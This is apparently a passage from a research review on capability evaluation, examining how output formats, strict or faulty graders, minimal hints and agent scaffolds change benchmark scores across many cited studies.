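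Mixing formats can also distort comparisons between abilities. Du and colleagues reported that when Mistral-7B's input got longer, it lost 34 points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with written answers, and 20 points on the multiple-choice MMLU. Wang and Bagci corrected for the score of about 25% that a model gets on MMLU by guessing. They found that the model had lost 48% of its ability on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU, so the larger loss was on MMLU. They could recompute 13 published rankings, and in nine of them the gap shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks within one format.

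These results apply to short answers. On longer tasks, including code and step-by-step reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, fewer than Wang and Bagci had predicted. Artificial damage also only approximates ordinary weakness, and all eight models are much less capable than current frontier systems.

### Agents that write code

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best counter-evidence for stronger models with tools. They studied skills, short documents of advice that a model writes after reviewing an agent's earlier attempts at similar tasks. They took one skill for SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark in which agents edit spreadsheets by writing Python code, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite it as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and continuous prose. A separate check confirmed that the content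 was unchanged. Six models, from Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.4, then attempted the test tasks three times with each version.

The format had no detectable effect on any of the six models. The p-values ran from 0.35 to 0.98, and for every model, results varied less between the four formats than between repeated runs with the same format. The test could detect other effects, since changing which model wrote the skills clearly changed the results for five of the six. These results don't prove that the formats are equivalent, because Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the differences stayed within a fixed margin, but any effect was probably small.

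This experiment varied what the agents read, not what they had to submit, so it is only indirect evidence about output formats. But Jo also varied the input, and performance collapsed completely, so the difference between input and output can't explain why the two results differ. A more likely reason is that Jo's model had to reproduce a text symbol for symbol, whereas the spreadsheet agents only had to understand some advice and could then write any code that worked. Model size may matter too, but the format had as little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, as on GPT-5.4.

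The same study suggests that output form still matters for strong agents. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's runs with and without skills and found that the skills often changed how it submitted its answers. It tended to leave a spreadsheet formula in the answer cell without skills, but with them it more often computed the result in Python and wrote the value. A person who opens the file in a spreadsheet program sees the same number either way, but software that doesn't evaluate formulas reads only text such as "=SUM(A1:A3)". Huang and colleagues conclude that the skills mostly corrected GPT-5.4's strategy and gave it no new ability.

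GPT-5.4 solved 37% of the tasks without a skill and between 42% and 52% with one, depending on which model wrote the skill. The skills also contained other advice, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the formulas. Still, this is the closest published parallel to the packed-bytes case, because in both a capable agent with code tools can work out the answer and then submit it in a form that the grader may not read correctly.

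### Where large effects appear

The studies differ in several ways at once, which is easier to see side by side.

| Study | What changed | Models | Code tools | Grading | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shepard | Multiple choice or free-form answer | One, 8 billion parameters | No | Different for each format | 64 points |
| Jo | Packaging of a text to copy | One, 1 billion parameters, compressed | No | Exact match | 9 of 9 to 0 of 9 |
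| Wang and Bagci | Required form of a short answer | Eight, up to 32 billion parameters, damaged | No | Exact template and correct content | Written formats 1.5 to 8 times as fragile as choosing |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | Multiple choice or open-ended answer | Five large models | No | Different for each format | −9 to +20 points, by benchmark |
| Huang and colleagues | Layout of the agent's instructions | Six, small to large | Yes | Contents of the edited spreadsheet | None detectable |

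Output format tends to affect accuracy most when models are weak, have no tools and are scored by graders that require an exact form. The best evidence for this comes from Wang and Bagci, who compared formats on the same questions and models and could separate broken templates from wrong answers. The other studies mostly agree, but none of them varied model strength, tools and grader strictness independently, so it isn't clear which of the three matters most.

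Strong agents that can run code should have much less trouble producing a difficult format, because a library can do the conversion, as with packed bytes. But a library doesn't help the agent determine which form the grader accepts. GPT-5.4 could write a value as easily as a formula, yet it often chose the formula. For such agents, a large format effect is therefore more likely to come from a wrong guess about the required form than from difficulty in producing it. This is an inference, because none of these studies had a strong agent with code tools submit the same answers in several output formats.

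## How graders turn small errors into zeros

How much a mistake lowers a score depends on the grader. Under exact-match grading, an answer with one wrong bit scores the same as an answer that is wrong throughout, so a model can get nearly every bit right and still score close to zero.

### Long answers

Suppose an answer has n symbols and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the rest. It gets the first two right with probability q × q, the first three with probability q × q × q, and the whole answer with probability

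P(exact match) = q^n

An answer of 256 bits, which fills only 32 bytes, gives these scores:

| Chance of getting each bit right | Average number of wrong bits | Exact-match score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 99.9% | 0.26 | 77% |
| 99% | 2.6 | 8% |
| 98% | 5.1 | 0.6% |

The best and worst of these models score about 97 points apart under exact match, but they would score two points apart if the grader gave credit for each correct bit.

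Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for length. A model with accuracy q per step can complete ln(s)/ln(q) steps in a row with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. Exact-match scores on long answers can therefore jump when a model improves only slightly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) checked whether exact match caused the sudden jumps in score that appeared as models grew. On three tasks the jumps remained under measures that give partial credit, so exact match can't be the whole explanation. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that smoother measures remove only some of the jumps.

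The independence assumption is also too simple. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding binary numbers, with about 200,000 prompts. The independent-error formula fit the results poorly. A model in which small errors accumulate in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, until they cross a threshold fit better. Under this model, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and eventually falls as a power of the length, which is slower than exponential decay. All three reasoning models did worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones.

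Errors can also cause more errors. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's earlier replies, its later accuracy dropped, although models that reason before answering were mostly unaffected. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the risk of error is concentrated at a few decision points and that most tokens add little to it. So q^n helps show how steeply exact-match scores can fall as answers get longer, but it poorly predicts any particular model's score.

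### Errors that repeat in every run

An agent that writes code breaks the assumption more drastically, because a wrong bit order in its program can make nearly every byte wrong in every run. Suppose two agents each produce 256 random-looking bits. One makes scattered errors, getting each bit right 99% of the time, while the other finds every bit but reverses the order within each byte.

| Measure | Scattered errors | Reversed bit order |
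| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 8% | 0% |
| Share of bits in agreement with the reference | 99% | About 50% |
| Chance of at least one exact answer in ten runs | 55% | 0% |
| Exact match after a bit-by-bit majority vote over three runs | 93% | 0% |
| Exact match after the evaluator reverses each byte | 0% | 100% |

With partial credit, the agent with scattered errors scores well, but the other agent gets about 50%, the same as random guessing, because reversing the bits in a random byte matches them against unrelated bits. An agent can therefore find the answer and still get a partial-credit score near chance.

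Voting corrects only scattered errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Their system asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes. It completed more than a million moves without an error. The method works only if the right answer is the most common one at each step, so it can't correct an agent that always picks the wrong convention.

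### Right answers that graders miss

Graders also reject answers with no wrong symbols in them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grader required a perfect grid in the requested layout. Some models put brackets around the rows or separated them with commas or slashes, so Beger and colleagues regraded the answers, accepting these layouts too.

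| Model (puzzles given as text, no tools) | Original score | Other layouts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 72.5% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 52.1% | 59.6% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 70.8% | 73.8% |
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 69.4% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% |

Most models gained little, and Beger and colleagues conclude that the layouts don't have a large effect on their overall results. But Sonnet 4 gained 59 puzzles, which moved it from about six points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to about six points ahead. A formatting penalty that falls mainly on one model can reverse a comparison even when the average effect is small.

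Exact match can reject a large share of correct answers when they are written in ordinary language. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, often because of a paraphrase or an incomplete reference list, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

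Agents' answers are harder to grade because they are buried in long outputs. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran a data-analysis agent on 153 questions with numerical answers. A human reviewer read the full transcripts and found the right answer in 72 of them. A grader that took the last number in the output marked 19 of the 72 correct, one that searched for the passage most relevant to the question marked 62 correct, and a language model marked 70 correct. None of the three accepted a wrong answer. The same outputs would have scored 12%, 41% or 46%, depending on the grader, against a true figure of 47%. The study's only reviewer could see the automatic grades, but deciding whether two numbers match leaves little room for bias.

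Problems with a strict grader can go unnoticed until models improve. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes part of Claude Opus 4.5's rise on that benchmark to changes in grading. Correcting the grades on eight tasks and dropping one impossible task raised the score from 78% to 95%. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a statistical interval around their own results. When their three runs agreed exactly, the interval had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Such cases were much less apparent when they built the benchmark and the best agents scored about 20%.

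A language model grader can fail because its input is faulty. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined software that turns recorded agent runs into text for a model to judge. The software copied the messages but left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged appeared blank. The files still matched their hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes) because they had been incomplete from the start.

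The judges handled the blank steps differently. When the text ended at the step being judged, Claude Opus 5 abstained at least once on every blank step. GPT-5.6 Luna marked 22 of the 27 correct blank steps as errors. After Xia and colleagues restored the tool calls, the number of correct steps Luna marked as errors fell from 23 to 7, out of 30. An evaluator who saw only Luna's original verdicts would have blamed the agent for errors in most of the correct steps.

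In interactive tests, one malformed reply can end the whole run. ARC Prize's *LLM Agents* describes a sample agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games. The agent must return exactly one valid action name per move. An empty reply, extra commentary or an invalid name causes an error that ends the game. A model that gave an invalid reply on 1% of its moves, independently, would have a 13% chance of getting through 200 moves.

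ARC Prize suggests taking the first valid action name in the reply, or a random action if there is none. These repairs keep the game going, but they can change the model's move. Given the reply "ACTION3 would lose, so ACTION5", the sample code plays ACTION3. The record then shows a bad move and no error message, even though the model chose ACTION5.

### Wrong answers that look valid

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, call an output silent if it has a valid form but the wrong content, because the software that receives it can't detect the error. They trained two models with fewer than a billion parameters to turn pizza orders into structured data, using six output formats, and tested them on 1,357 orders written by people. Each order has one of four outcomes, so

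correct + silent error + unparseable + refused = 100%

The larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did as follows in four of the formats.

| Output format | Correct | Silent error | Unparseable | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Nested brackets | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Terse symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |

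JSON scores slightly higher than terse symbols on exact match, but it produced nearly twice as many silent errors, meaning orders that are readable but wrong. A restaurant can ask a customer to repeat an order that its software can't read, but after a silent error the customer gets the wrong pizza. A grader that checked only whether orders were valid would also be badly misleading, since it would give JSON 96.5%.

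Plain words have an advantage partly because they keep a negation like "no onions" as the customer said it, while the other formats require the model to translate it into a symbol or structure. Qwen made silent negation errors on 0.2% of orders with plain words and 2.0% with nested brackets. Restricting a model to valid outputs, as some software does, would eliminate the unparseable answers but leave the silent errors. Ahmed and colleagues tested only very small models on one kind of task, and the differences may shrink in larger models.

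A faulty grader can also pass answers that a working one would reject. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an example in τ-bench, where agents handle customer service requests by changing a database. To grade a run, τ-bench records the state the agent left, resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it, and compares the two results. It never restores the agent's state. The first score is unaffected, but Chen's own software graded each run again after the session and so compared the reference solution with itself. As a result, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

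Chen corrected the scores of 4,320 runs by replaying the recorded tool calls in a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and every verdict that changed went from pass to fail. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place (98.0%) to third (64.4%). Qwen3.7-Plus moved into first place with 73.1%, though its lead over Qwen3.8-Max was too small to be reliable.

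Chen also planted faults in graders to test whether eight checks would find them. The checks caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the fault made a detectable difference. They all missed another weakness in the original grader, which accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one, such as 54 in 540. Errors of this kind are probably harder to catch in practice than false zeros, because evaluators have less reason to look at the runs when the score is good.

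### Is following the format part of the ability?

When a claim is about a system that needs a particular format, following format instructions is itself a capability, and a model that ignores them should get a zero. If a restaurant's software can't read an order, it doesn't matter that the model understood the customer. A company choosing a model for that job should test it with the software the restaurant will use and count malformed orders as failures.

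Another reason for strictness, from Meyerson and colleagues, is that a format error may indicate that the reasoning was wrong too. Their system throws out suspicious replies and asks again, which makes sense when each step is tiny and a new attempt takes little compute. The argument is weaker as a general defence of strict grading, because Sonnet 4's 59 extra puzzles were all correct, and most of the broken templates from Wang and Bagci's damaged models contained the right answer. An evaluator can test the argument by converting the malformed answers and comparing their accuracy with that of the well-formed ones.

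Strict grading is wrong when the claim concerns an underlying skill that doesn't depend on the format. Brackets around a row of digits, for example, are unrelated to a model's ability to reason about grids. And if the prompt never states a bit order, a model that uses a different one from the grader hasn't ignored an instruction.

Even when a grader accepts every layout, the score can mismeasure the skill. Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state the rule it had used. When the puzzles were given as text, many correct grids came from shortcuts, such as comparing the numbers that stood for colours. When the puzzles were given as images, the models often described the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules on text puzzles and understated it on image puzzles.

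The Tower of Hanoi is a harder case, because writing out the moves is part of the task. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, disputed a finding that reasoning models collapse on larger versions of the puzzle. A puzzle with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, the full list would exceed the models' output limits. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, and several models did very well, though in only a few trials. He argued that the original test failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing".

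However, output limits can't explain most of the collapse. It usually began before nine disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop early, but they may also have made mistakes. Sinha and colleagues argue that carrying out a known plan is a separate ability from devising one. To test how well models carry out a plan, they gave them everything needed to keep a running total. Without intermediate reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

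A failed list of moves is therefore evidence that the model executes steps unreliably, and a working program is evidence that it knows the method. The list is the better test if the model will have to act without tools. If it can run code, the program is enough, because the computer will carry out the moves.

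## What a minimal hint changes

Lawsen's request for a program instead of a list of moves also suggested a method, so the models that then did well on the Tower of Hanoi had received a kind of hint. A hint of one or two sentences can change a score as much as a new output format. In the packed-bytes case, a hint could state a convention or suggest a method. A third kind of hint gives the model part of the solution.

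### Three kinds of hint

In an invented example, an agent receives a log of when visitors entered and left a museum and has to report the largest number of people inside at once.

| What the hint does | Example | What a restored score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completes the specification | "If one visitor leaves in the same second as another arrives, count both as inside." | The original text allowed two answers |
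| Suggests a strategy | "Put all arrivals and departures in one list, sorted by time, and keep a running count." | The agent could carry out the method but hadn't chosen it |
| Supplies part of the solution | "The museum was fullest at 14:32:07." | The agent could do the rest |

Only the first two are minimal hints. The third removes the search for the busiest moment of the day, so the agent only has to count the people inside at one given time.

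Whether a hint suggests a strategy or gives away part of the solution depends on the task. Most programmers would think of the running count themselves, so suggesting it gives away little. But if finding one idea is the only hard part of a maths problem, naming that idea gives away most of the answer.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

The best evidence on hints comes from programming languages that models have rarely seen. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked five models to solve 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately awkward and have almost no practical use. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Unlambda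 builds everything out of a few basic functions.

The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. Scores in the esoteric languages ranged from 0% to 11%, even though every prompt contained documentation for the language. GPT-5.4 got the highest of these scores, solving 9 of the 80 problems in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter (the program that runs the code).

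Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant. Solved examples show what an acceptable answer looks like, so an unstated convention probably does not explain these low scores.

A follow-up study shows that the scores were still far below what the strongest models could do. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, use a command line and run their programs any number of times. They had three submissions per problem, one of which had to pass all six hidden tests.

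| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting. Its score rose from 0% to 100% in Whitespace and from at most 6.2% to 98.8% in Brainfuck.

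Whitespace is the language most like packed bytes, because a model can't easily see or type the required output. Without tools, models often included visible characters, which the interpreter rejected. As an agent, Opus 4.6 first wrote a short program that translates readable instructions into spaces, tabs and line breaks, and used it from the first problem on. Every model in the first study scored zero in Whitespace, but in the second study no agent scored higher in any other language than it did in Whitespace.

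In Brainfuck, the agents needed a more elaborate version of the same idea. The language has no variables, each cell holds only a number from 0 to 255, and a typed 5 is read as its character code, 53. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three programs by hand, none longer than 115 bytes. Its handwritten program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, was 1,884 bytes long and failed.

Opus then wrote a Python library that generates Brainfuck. The library tracks the current position and prints the commands for operations such as copying a cell. It stores a large number as a row of decimal digits, with a separate cell for the sign. The program it generated for the addition problem was 24,500 bytes long and passed all six tests. Opus reused the library for later problems.

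Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming. The prompt didn't suggest it, although it did include a language reference, useful code patterns and a list of common mistakes.

Banning generators cut the number of Brainfuck problems Opus 4.6 solved from 64 to 27, and the number GPT-5.4 solved from 79 to 29. The ban worked by removing the command line, so part of the drop may come from losing the command line's other uses. The generator's language made little difference to GPT-5.4, which solved 79 problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Metaprogramming doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's improvement over the first study, where it solved at most 5 problems, since it still solved 29 without generators.

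### Written advice and working code

The weaker agents might have failed at Brainfuck because they never thought of writing a generator, in which case a strategy hint should help them. Sharma and colleagues tested this by condensing Opus 4.6's approach into written advice for the agents. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test unusual inputs, and fix the generator instead of patching its output.

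In another condition, the agents received the same advice plus a folder of working helper code, taken mainly from Opus 4.6's sessions. For Brainfuck, the folder contained functions for managing cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, along with some notes. It contained no solved problems or test answers.

| Agent and language | No help (of 80) | Written advice | Advice and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
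| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice had almost no effect. GPT-5.4 mini's gains of three and four problems are small, though they may be real, because repeated sessions of the main experiment differed by at most two. When given the code, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus 4.6 had solved without help. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini mainly lacked the ability to build the tools, rather than the idea of building them.

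This explanation fits Brainfuck better than Befunge-98. The Befunge-98 code was only a small simulator for testing programs, and the agents could already run programs in an interpreter. It isn't clear why a second way to run them took GPT-5.4 mini from 15 problems to 64. The simulator may have made it easier to test many inputs or see where a program went wrong, but Sharma and colleagues didn't investigate this.

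The advice also wrongly mentioned a single hidden submission, when the agents had three. But the agents that received the code read the same advice, so this error can't explain why the code helped so much more.

The helper code is a hint of the third kind, because it does some of the hardest parts of each problem. Sonnet 4.6 scores 80% on Brainfuck with the code and 15% without it, so counting this hint, its elicitation gap is at least 65 percentage points. That gap is the right measure of what a person could do with Sonnet, because the code now exists and takes no effort to supply, but it would be a misleading measure of what Sonnet can work out alone.

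Haiku 4.5's score of 4 out of 80 could have many causes, but its score of 7 with both the method and the tools makes a real limit in its capability more likely. Different code might still have helped it more.

### Clearer instructions

Specification hints have a better record than advice. In the OSWorld benchmark, agents do tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read the grading code for 361 OSWorld tasks and rewrite the instructions to state what the grader required. Three agents attempted each task three times with each version of the instructions.

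| Agent | Average success, original | Average success, clarified | All three runs succeed, original | All three runs succeed, clarified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible as written. One asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its grader accepted only a document with exactly three entries. Agents failed all three runs with the original text and passed all three when the text asked for three addresses instead. They had been right to list five in the original runs, so the grader caused those failures.

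Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared clear instructions with extra attempts. When they told GPT-5 only that it had failed and let it retry up to five times, it scored 64.5%, less than in a single attempt with clear instructions. Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same either way. Kimi K2.5 gained more from retries than from clear instructions, reaching 62.3%, so unclear instructions probably accounted for a smaller share of its failures.

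*DetourBench* (2026) compares agents on the same problems with and without one signposting sentence, holding everything else fixed. Across 160 pairs, removing the sentence lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points. Without it, agents were also 63 points less likely to use the view that the benchmark provides, and they read more material unrelated to the problem.

The sentence also made agents more efficient on problems they could solve without it. In 176 pairs where both runs solved the problem, the average efficiency score was 0.76 with the sentence and 0.64 without. A pass/fail evaluation would have missed this gain. The true effect on success may be larger than 41 points, because agents with the sentence were close to the maximum on most problems.

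### Advice that doesn't help

Other tests of strategy hints mostly agree with the Brainfuck result. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of agents with different senses have to coordinate, and each agent can receive messages only through the senses it has. The benchmark offers three levels of hint, from abstract principles to a full procedure with named roles. None of them made GPT-5.6 Luna more successful than it was without a hint.

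*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight models with more pointed advice. For instance, a request to verify some claims now included an instruction to check what the user in question had actually written. Agents investigated more, and their decisions improved by an average of 7.9 points on Reddit tasks, but the average change on tasks about suspicious Wikipedia articles was zero. Five of the eight models made worse decisions on the Wikipedia tasks, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 10.9 points. A hint can therefore change an agent's behaviour as intended without improving its decisions, so evaluators should measure both.

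Advice based on an agent's own experience can also lower its performance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned earlier runs of each OSWorld task into a plan for the next attempt. This raised GPT-5's average success from 68.1% to 71.0% but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 71.3%. They suspect Sonnet's score fell because it often works through code, and the software that wrote the plans couldn't easily detect the code's effects from screenshots.

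Facts about the problem can help much more than advice, as one would expect if they supply part of the solution. *Memphis* (2026) tests agents in a simulation where they have to get lamps made. The hint includes where to buy parts, who can wire them, and the fact that phone stands work well but are scarce. A model called Sol averaged 9.2 lamps per trial with the hint and 1.0 without it. The test used five random starting conditions, but the 95% intervals are far apart, at 7.4 to 11.2 lamps with the hint and 0.0 to 2.6 without.

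Solution hints can also help find where an agent fails. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent had to work out how many people each of several channels would reach and then choose the best set. It scored 0.31 without help and 0.62 when given the correct population data. In a separate run, it was told only that this was a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items within a limit. It applied the right method to its own faulty data and got the wrong answer, but still scored 0.85 because the scoring gave credit for intermediate steps.

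Two studies from 2025 found similar differences between models that are now old. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) tested hints with and without tools on 50 puzzles that each hide a piece of text behind weak encryption. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Model | No tools, no hint | No tools, hint | Tools, no hint | Tools, hint |
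| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 32% | 32% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 26% | 34% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4% | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 4% | 10% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 benefited from hints only when it had tools to act on them. Llama-3.1-70B did worse with both hints and tools, solving six puzzles instead of nine, though a drop that small could be chance. Muzsai and colleagues write that hints hurt small models with tools, especially Llama-3.1-8B, by encouraging brute-force scripts that ran out of memory. Their results, however, show a small gain for Llama-3.1-8B.

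Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents started from one record-setting program and tried to reproduce the next record. Their score was

recovered speedup = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

so 1 means that the agent matched the next record. Hints described the improvement in pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), in plain text or as a short paper.

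With the simplest search method, o3-mini scored 0.40 with pseudocode alone but only 0.24 with all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 improved from at most 0.13 with any single hint to 0.30 with all three. With the most elaborate search method, however, o3-mini did slightly better with all three hints.

One record relied on a new software library. When Zhao and colleagues added documentation for it, both models did slightly worse, so more information did not always help models of that generation.

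### Whether a hint makes the task easier

A sceptic could dismiss all the gains above by saying that the hinted task is different and easier, so the original low score stands. Whether this objection is right depends on the kind of hint and on the claim the score is meant to support.

A pure specification hint doesn't change the work the agent has to do. The museum agent has to process the same log whichever way it counts people who pass at the door, and stating a bit order likewise leaves the work unchanged. Without such a hint, the test partly measures whether the agent guesses the evaluator's convention, which is rarely what anyone wants to measure.

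Some tests are exceptions and should leave requests unclear, because handling unclear requests is part of the job they test. For example, a user who asks an assistant to "make Times New Roman the default font" may mean for the current document or for all future ones, and a good assistant would make a sensible guess or ask. The grader for such a test has to accept every reasonable reading.

It is hard to write a hint that only clarifies what a task requires. One of the rewritten OSWorld tasks asks the agent to add a row about the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table. The new text clarifies the task by listing the columns, but it also gives the exact address of LeCun's profile, which saves the agent a search. Success rose from 0% to 100%, and there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from the clarification.

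Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues corrected 25 rewrites by hand. Five had made the task trivial, for example by including the web address that the agent was supposed to find. The other 20 had made the task impossible, so a careless hint is more likely to do that than to give away the answer. The researchers reviewed only tasks whose success rate had changed a lot, so smaller giveaways may remain, and GPT-5's gain of 10.5 points is probably a slight overestimate of the effect of clarity alone.

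Whether the score with or without a strategy hint is more relevant depends on who would provide the hint outside the test. The hinted score is the relevant one for assessing misuse, because a knowledgeable person can type the same hint. If the claim is that an agent can do a job unsupervised, the score without the hint is more relevant, since choosing the method is part of the job.

The length of a hint is a poor measure of how much it gives away. The word "knapsack" may spare a model the hardest step of a problem, while several hundred words of good advice did not help Sonnet 4.6 solve any more Brainfuck problems. The objection also implies that a hint that makes a task easier should raise the score. If a detailed strategy hint doesn't change the score, choosing the strategy probably wasn't the main obstacle.

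The sceptic is right about hints that supply part of the solution. Sol's 9.2 lamps are evidence that it can organise production once it knows the suppliers, but they don't show whether it could have found the suppliers itself.

### Three controls

An evaluator can test much of this directly. The simplest control is an irrelevant hint of the same length, such as "The museum has two floors, and its shop closes half an hour before the galleries." Like the stated convention in the text arms of the packed-bytes experiment, it shows what extra text does by itself. The effect can be negative, as with the documentation that lowered scores in the speedrunning study. The effect of the hint's content is then

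S(hint) − S(irrelevant hint)

The evaluator should also keep a version with no added text, because some agents may try to use the irrelevant details and do worse than with the plain prompt.

Another control is to reuse the hint, word for word, on new tasks. The advice to keep a running count would also work for hotel bookings or server connections, so it describes a general method. A hint such as "14:32:07" would be useless for any other log.

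The Brainfuck code passes part of this test, since the same files helped with dozens of problems. But Opus 4.6 developed most of it while solving those same 80 problems, so it may work better on them than on others. A fairer test would use Brainfuck problems written after the code was finished.

The last control is to give the same hint to half of the human baseliners, skilled people who attempt the tasks for comparison. If the people without the hint also split between two answers, the task text is ambiguous and the hint should become a permanent part of it. If they do well without the hint and the agent doesn't, the agent is missing something that people supply for themselves, and its hinted score is not evidence that it matches them.

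Sharma and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how many of the 80 problems a good programmer would solve in Brainfuck after reading the same advice. Many would probably write a generator too. If they also needed the helper code to get far, Sonnet 4.6's score of 12 problems would look less like a weakness of the model and more like the normal result of starting without tools.

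## How much scaffolds and budgets change scores

Sonnet 4.6 solved far more Brainfuck problems once it had helper code, which is as much a new tool as a hint. Tools are part of the scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change a score even without added hints about the task. On one set of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 17.5% in one scaffold and 98.0% in another at the same reasoning setting. On coding tasks, though, in several careful comparisons, switching scaffolds changed scores little more than rerunning the same one did.

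### What the scaffold controls

The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of the run so far, carries out the action the model requests, and adds the result to the record. These steps repeat until the model submits an answer or the scaffold ends the run. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, notes that the scaffold's design affects what the model sees, which actions it can take, and whether its errors get corrected.

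The record of a long run can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The scaffold may then delete the oldest part, replace it with a summary, or end the run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three coding scaffolds: Claude Code and OpenCode, which write a summary, and mini-SWE-agent, which ends the run.

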